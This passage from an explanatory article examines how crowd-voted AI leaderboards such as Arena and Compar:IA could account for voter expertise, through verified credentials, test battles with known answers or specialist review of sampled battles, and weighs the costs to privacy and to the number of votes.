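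The eight occupational rankings that Arena launched at the same time have the same limitation. The medicine and healthcare ranking covers prompts about medicine, whoever wrote them.

### Verified profiles

The most direct remedy is to ask voters about their qualifications and check the answers. SciArena's first voters were published researchers, and Scale AI has its voters' résumés. A job title is only a rough guide to expertise, but it is much better than no information.

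Verifying expertise reduces voters' privacy because arenas publish some of their conversations. A question about a rare heart defect is fairly anonymous on its own, but much less so with a label showing that a children's heart surgeon in a particular city wrote it. Compar:IA already withholds about 5% of conversations because its software detects personal data in them. Termignon and colleagues say that people are often reluctant to enter work-related questions that the site might publish. Labelling conversations with professions could discourage the experts whose votes the site wants.

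A site can reduce this risk by storing credentials separately and publishing only a ranking for each field. It could also check a doctor's licence once, keep the label "medicine" and delete the document. Voters would still have to trust the site with their details, and some would leave rather than do so.

Even with full cooperation, the number of expert votes might be small. Arena's text ranking has averaged about 200,000 votes a month. Suppose 3.2% of its prompts are about health, as on Compar:IA, and health professionals write 11% of those, as on Scale AI's platform. That gives about 700 votes a month. With two models per battle, spreading these votes evenly over 427 models would give each model just over three battles a month. Limiting the ranking to 20 leading models would raise this to about 70 each, still too few to separate models with similar scores.

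Giving extra weight to a small group also makes the result less precise. In the medical example, counting each expert vote five times would raise the correct answer's share from 47.5% to 63%, but the result would be about as precise as an unweighted result from 56% as many votes.

Experts who volunteer their credentials may also differ from those who do not, for example by being more interested in AI or less worried about privacy. If expert votes count for more, people with a stake in the ranking also have more reason to fake expertise. Arena has had to guard against manipulation even with equal weights. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, reported that the site was adding logins and a test to keep out bots. Logins make it harder to vote repeatedly but do not verify a voter's expertise.

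### Battles with known answers

A site could measure voters' competence without asking who they are. It could occasionally show a voter a pair of answers in which reviewers had already found an error in one, and record whether the voter chose the other.

In the medical example, suppose each voter judges five such battles and passes by getting at least four right. About 92% of experts would pass, and about 9% of lay voters. Lay voters would still make up about a third of those who passed, because there are so many more of them. But counting only the votes of those who passed would raise the correct answer's share from 47.5% to about 73%.

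This remedy would reduce voters' privacy only slightly, since a site could attach the results to a random code in the visitor's browser. It would also give more weight to a lay voter who looks up the answer, which is reasonable if the aim is accuracy. It does not depend on agreement with the crowd, so an expert who was right when most people were wrong would also gain weight.

The main drawback is the time the test takes voters. Visitors come to ask their own questions, and most cast too few votes to complete five battles. In this example, only 21% of those who completed the test would pass. The ranking would therefore depend heavily on regular visitors, who LMSYS expected in 2024 would mostly be hobbyists and researchers interested in AI.

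Each test would also cover only one subject, so the site would need a separate set of battles for each field. It would have to replace them regularly, since people could share the answers. Reviewers would have to make the errors realistic, because mistakes that are too obvious would measure attention more than knowledge.

### Several judges for the same battle

Arenas could also show the same battle to several people. Voters could then be compared on the same prompts, which would make their reliability scores more meaningful. But if five people judge every battle, the same number of votes covers only a fifth as many battles. The extra judges also do not know what the prompt's author wanted, and they may share the crowd's mistakes.

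A better use of shared battles may be to send a random sample to specialists. At four minutes per battle, about the pace of LMSYS's graduate students in 2024, getting one verdict on each of 2,000 battles would take about 133 hours, though difficult medical or legal questions would take longer. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the overall rate of disagreement between specialists and the crowd to within about two percentage points, but estimates for each subject would be less precise.

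Comparing the crowd's choices with specialists' choices in each subject would show where they differ most. The site could then use specialists' votes in those subjects and the crowd's votes in the rest, without assigning a weight to any anonymous voter. Compar:IA is considering a related approach, in which professional fields would have separate arenas with selected participants and stricter access.

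### A design choice

Arena and Compar:IA cannot weight their votes by expertise because they chose to make voting easy and to collect little information about voters. That choice attracts many people with different questions, protects their privacy and suits a ranking of what the public likes. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it wanted an interface that was easy to use, and Compar:IA avoids accounts for the same reason.

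A site can collect votes on unlabelled answers and still learn about its voters' expertise. It can hide the models' names but know the voters' professions, as Scale AI does, or leave voters anonymous and test what they know. Both options cost money and would probably reduce the number of votes.

Either change would mainly help with future votes. Arena probably cannot contact the people who cast most of the roughly nine million votes behind its text ranking, though it could still ask account holders about their expertise.
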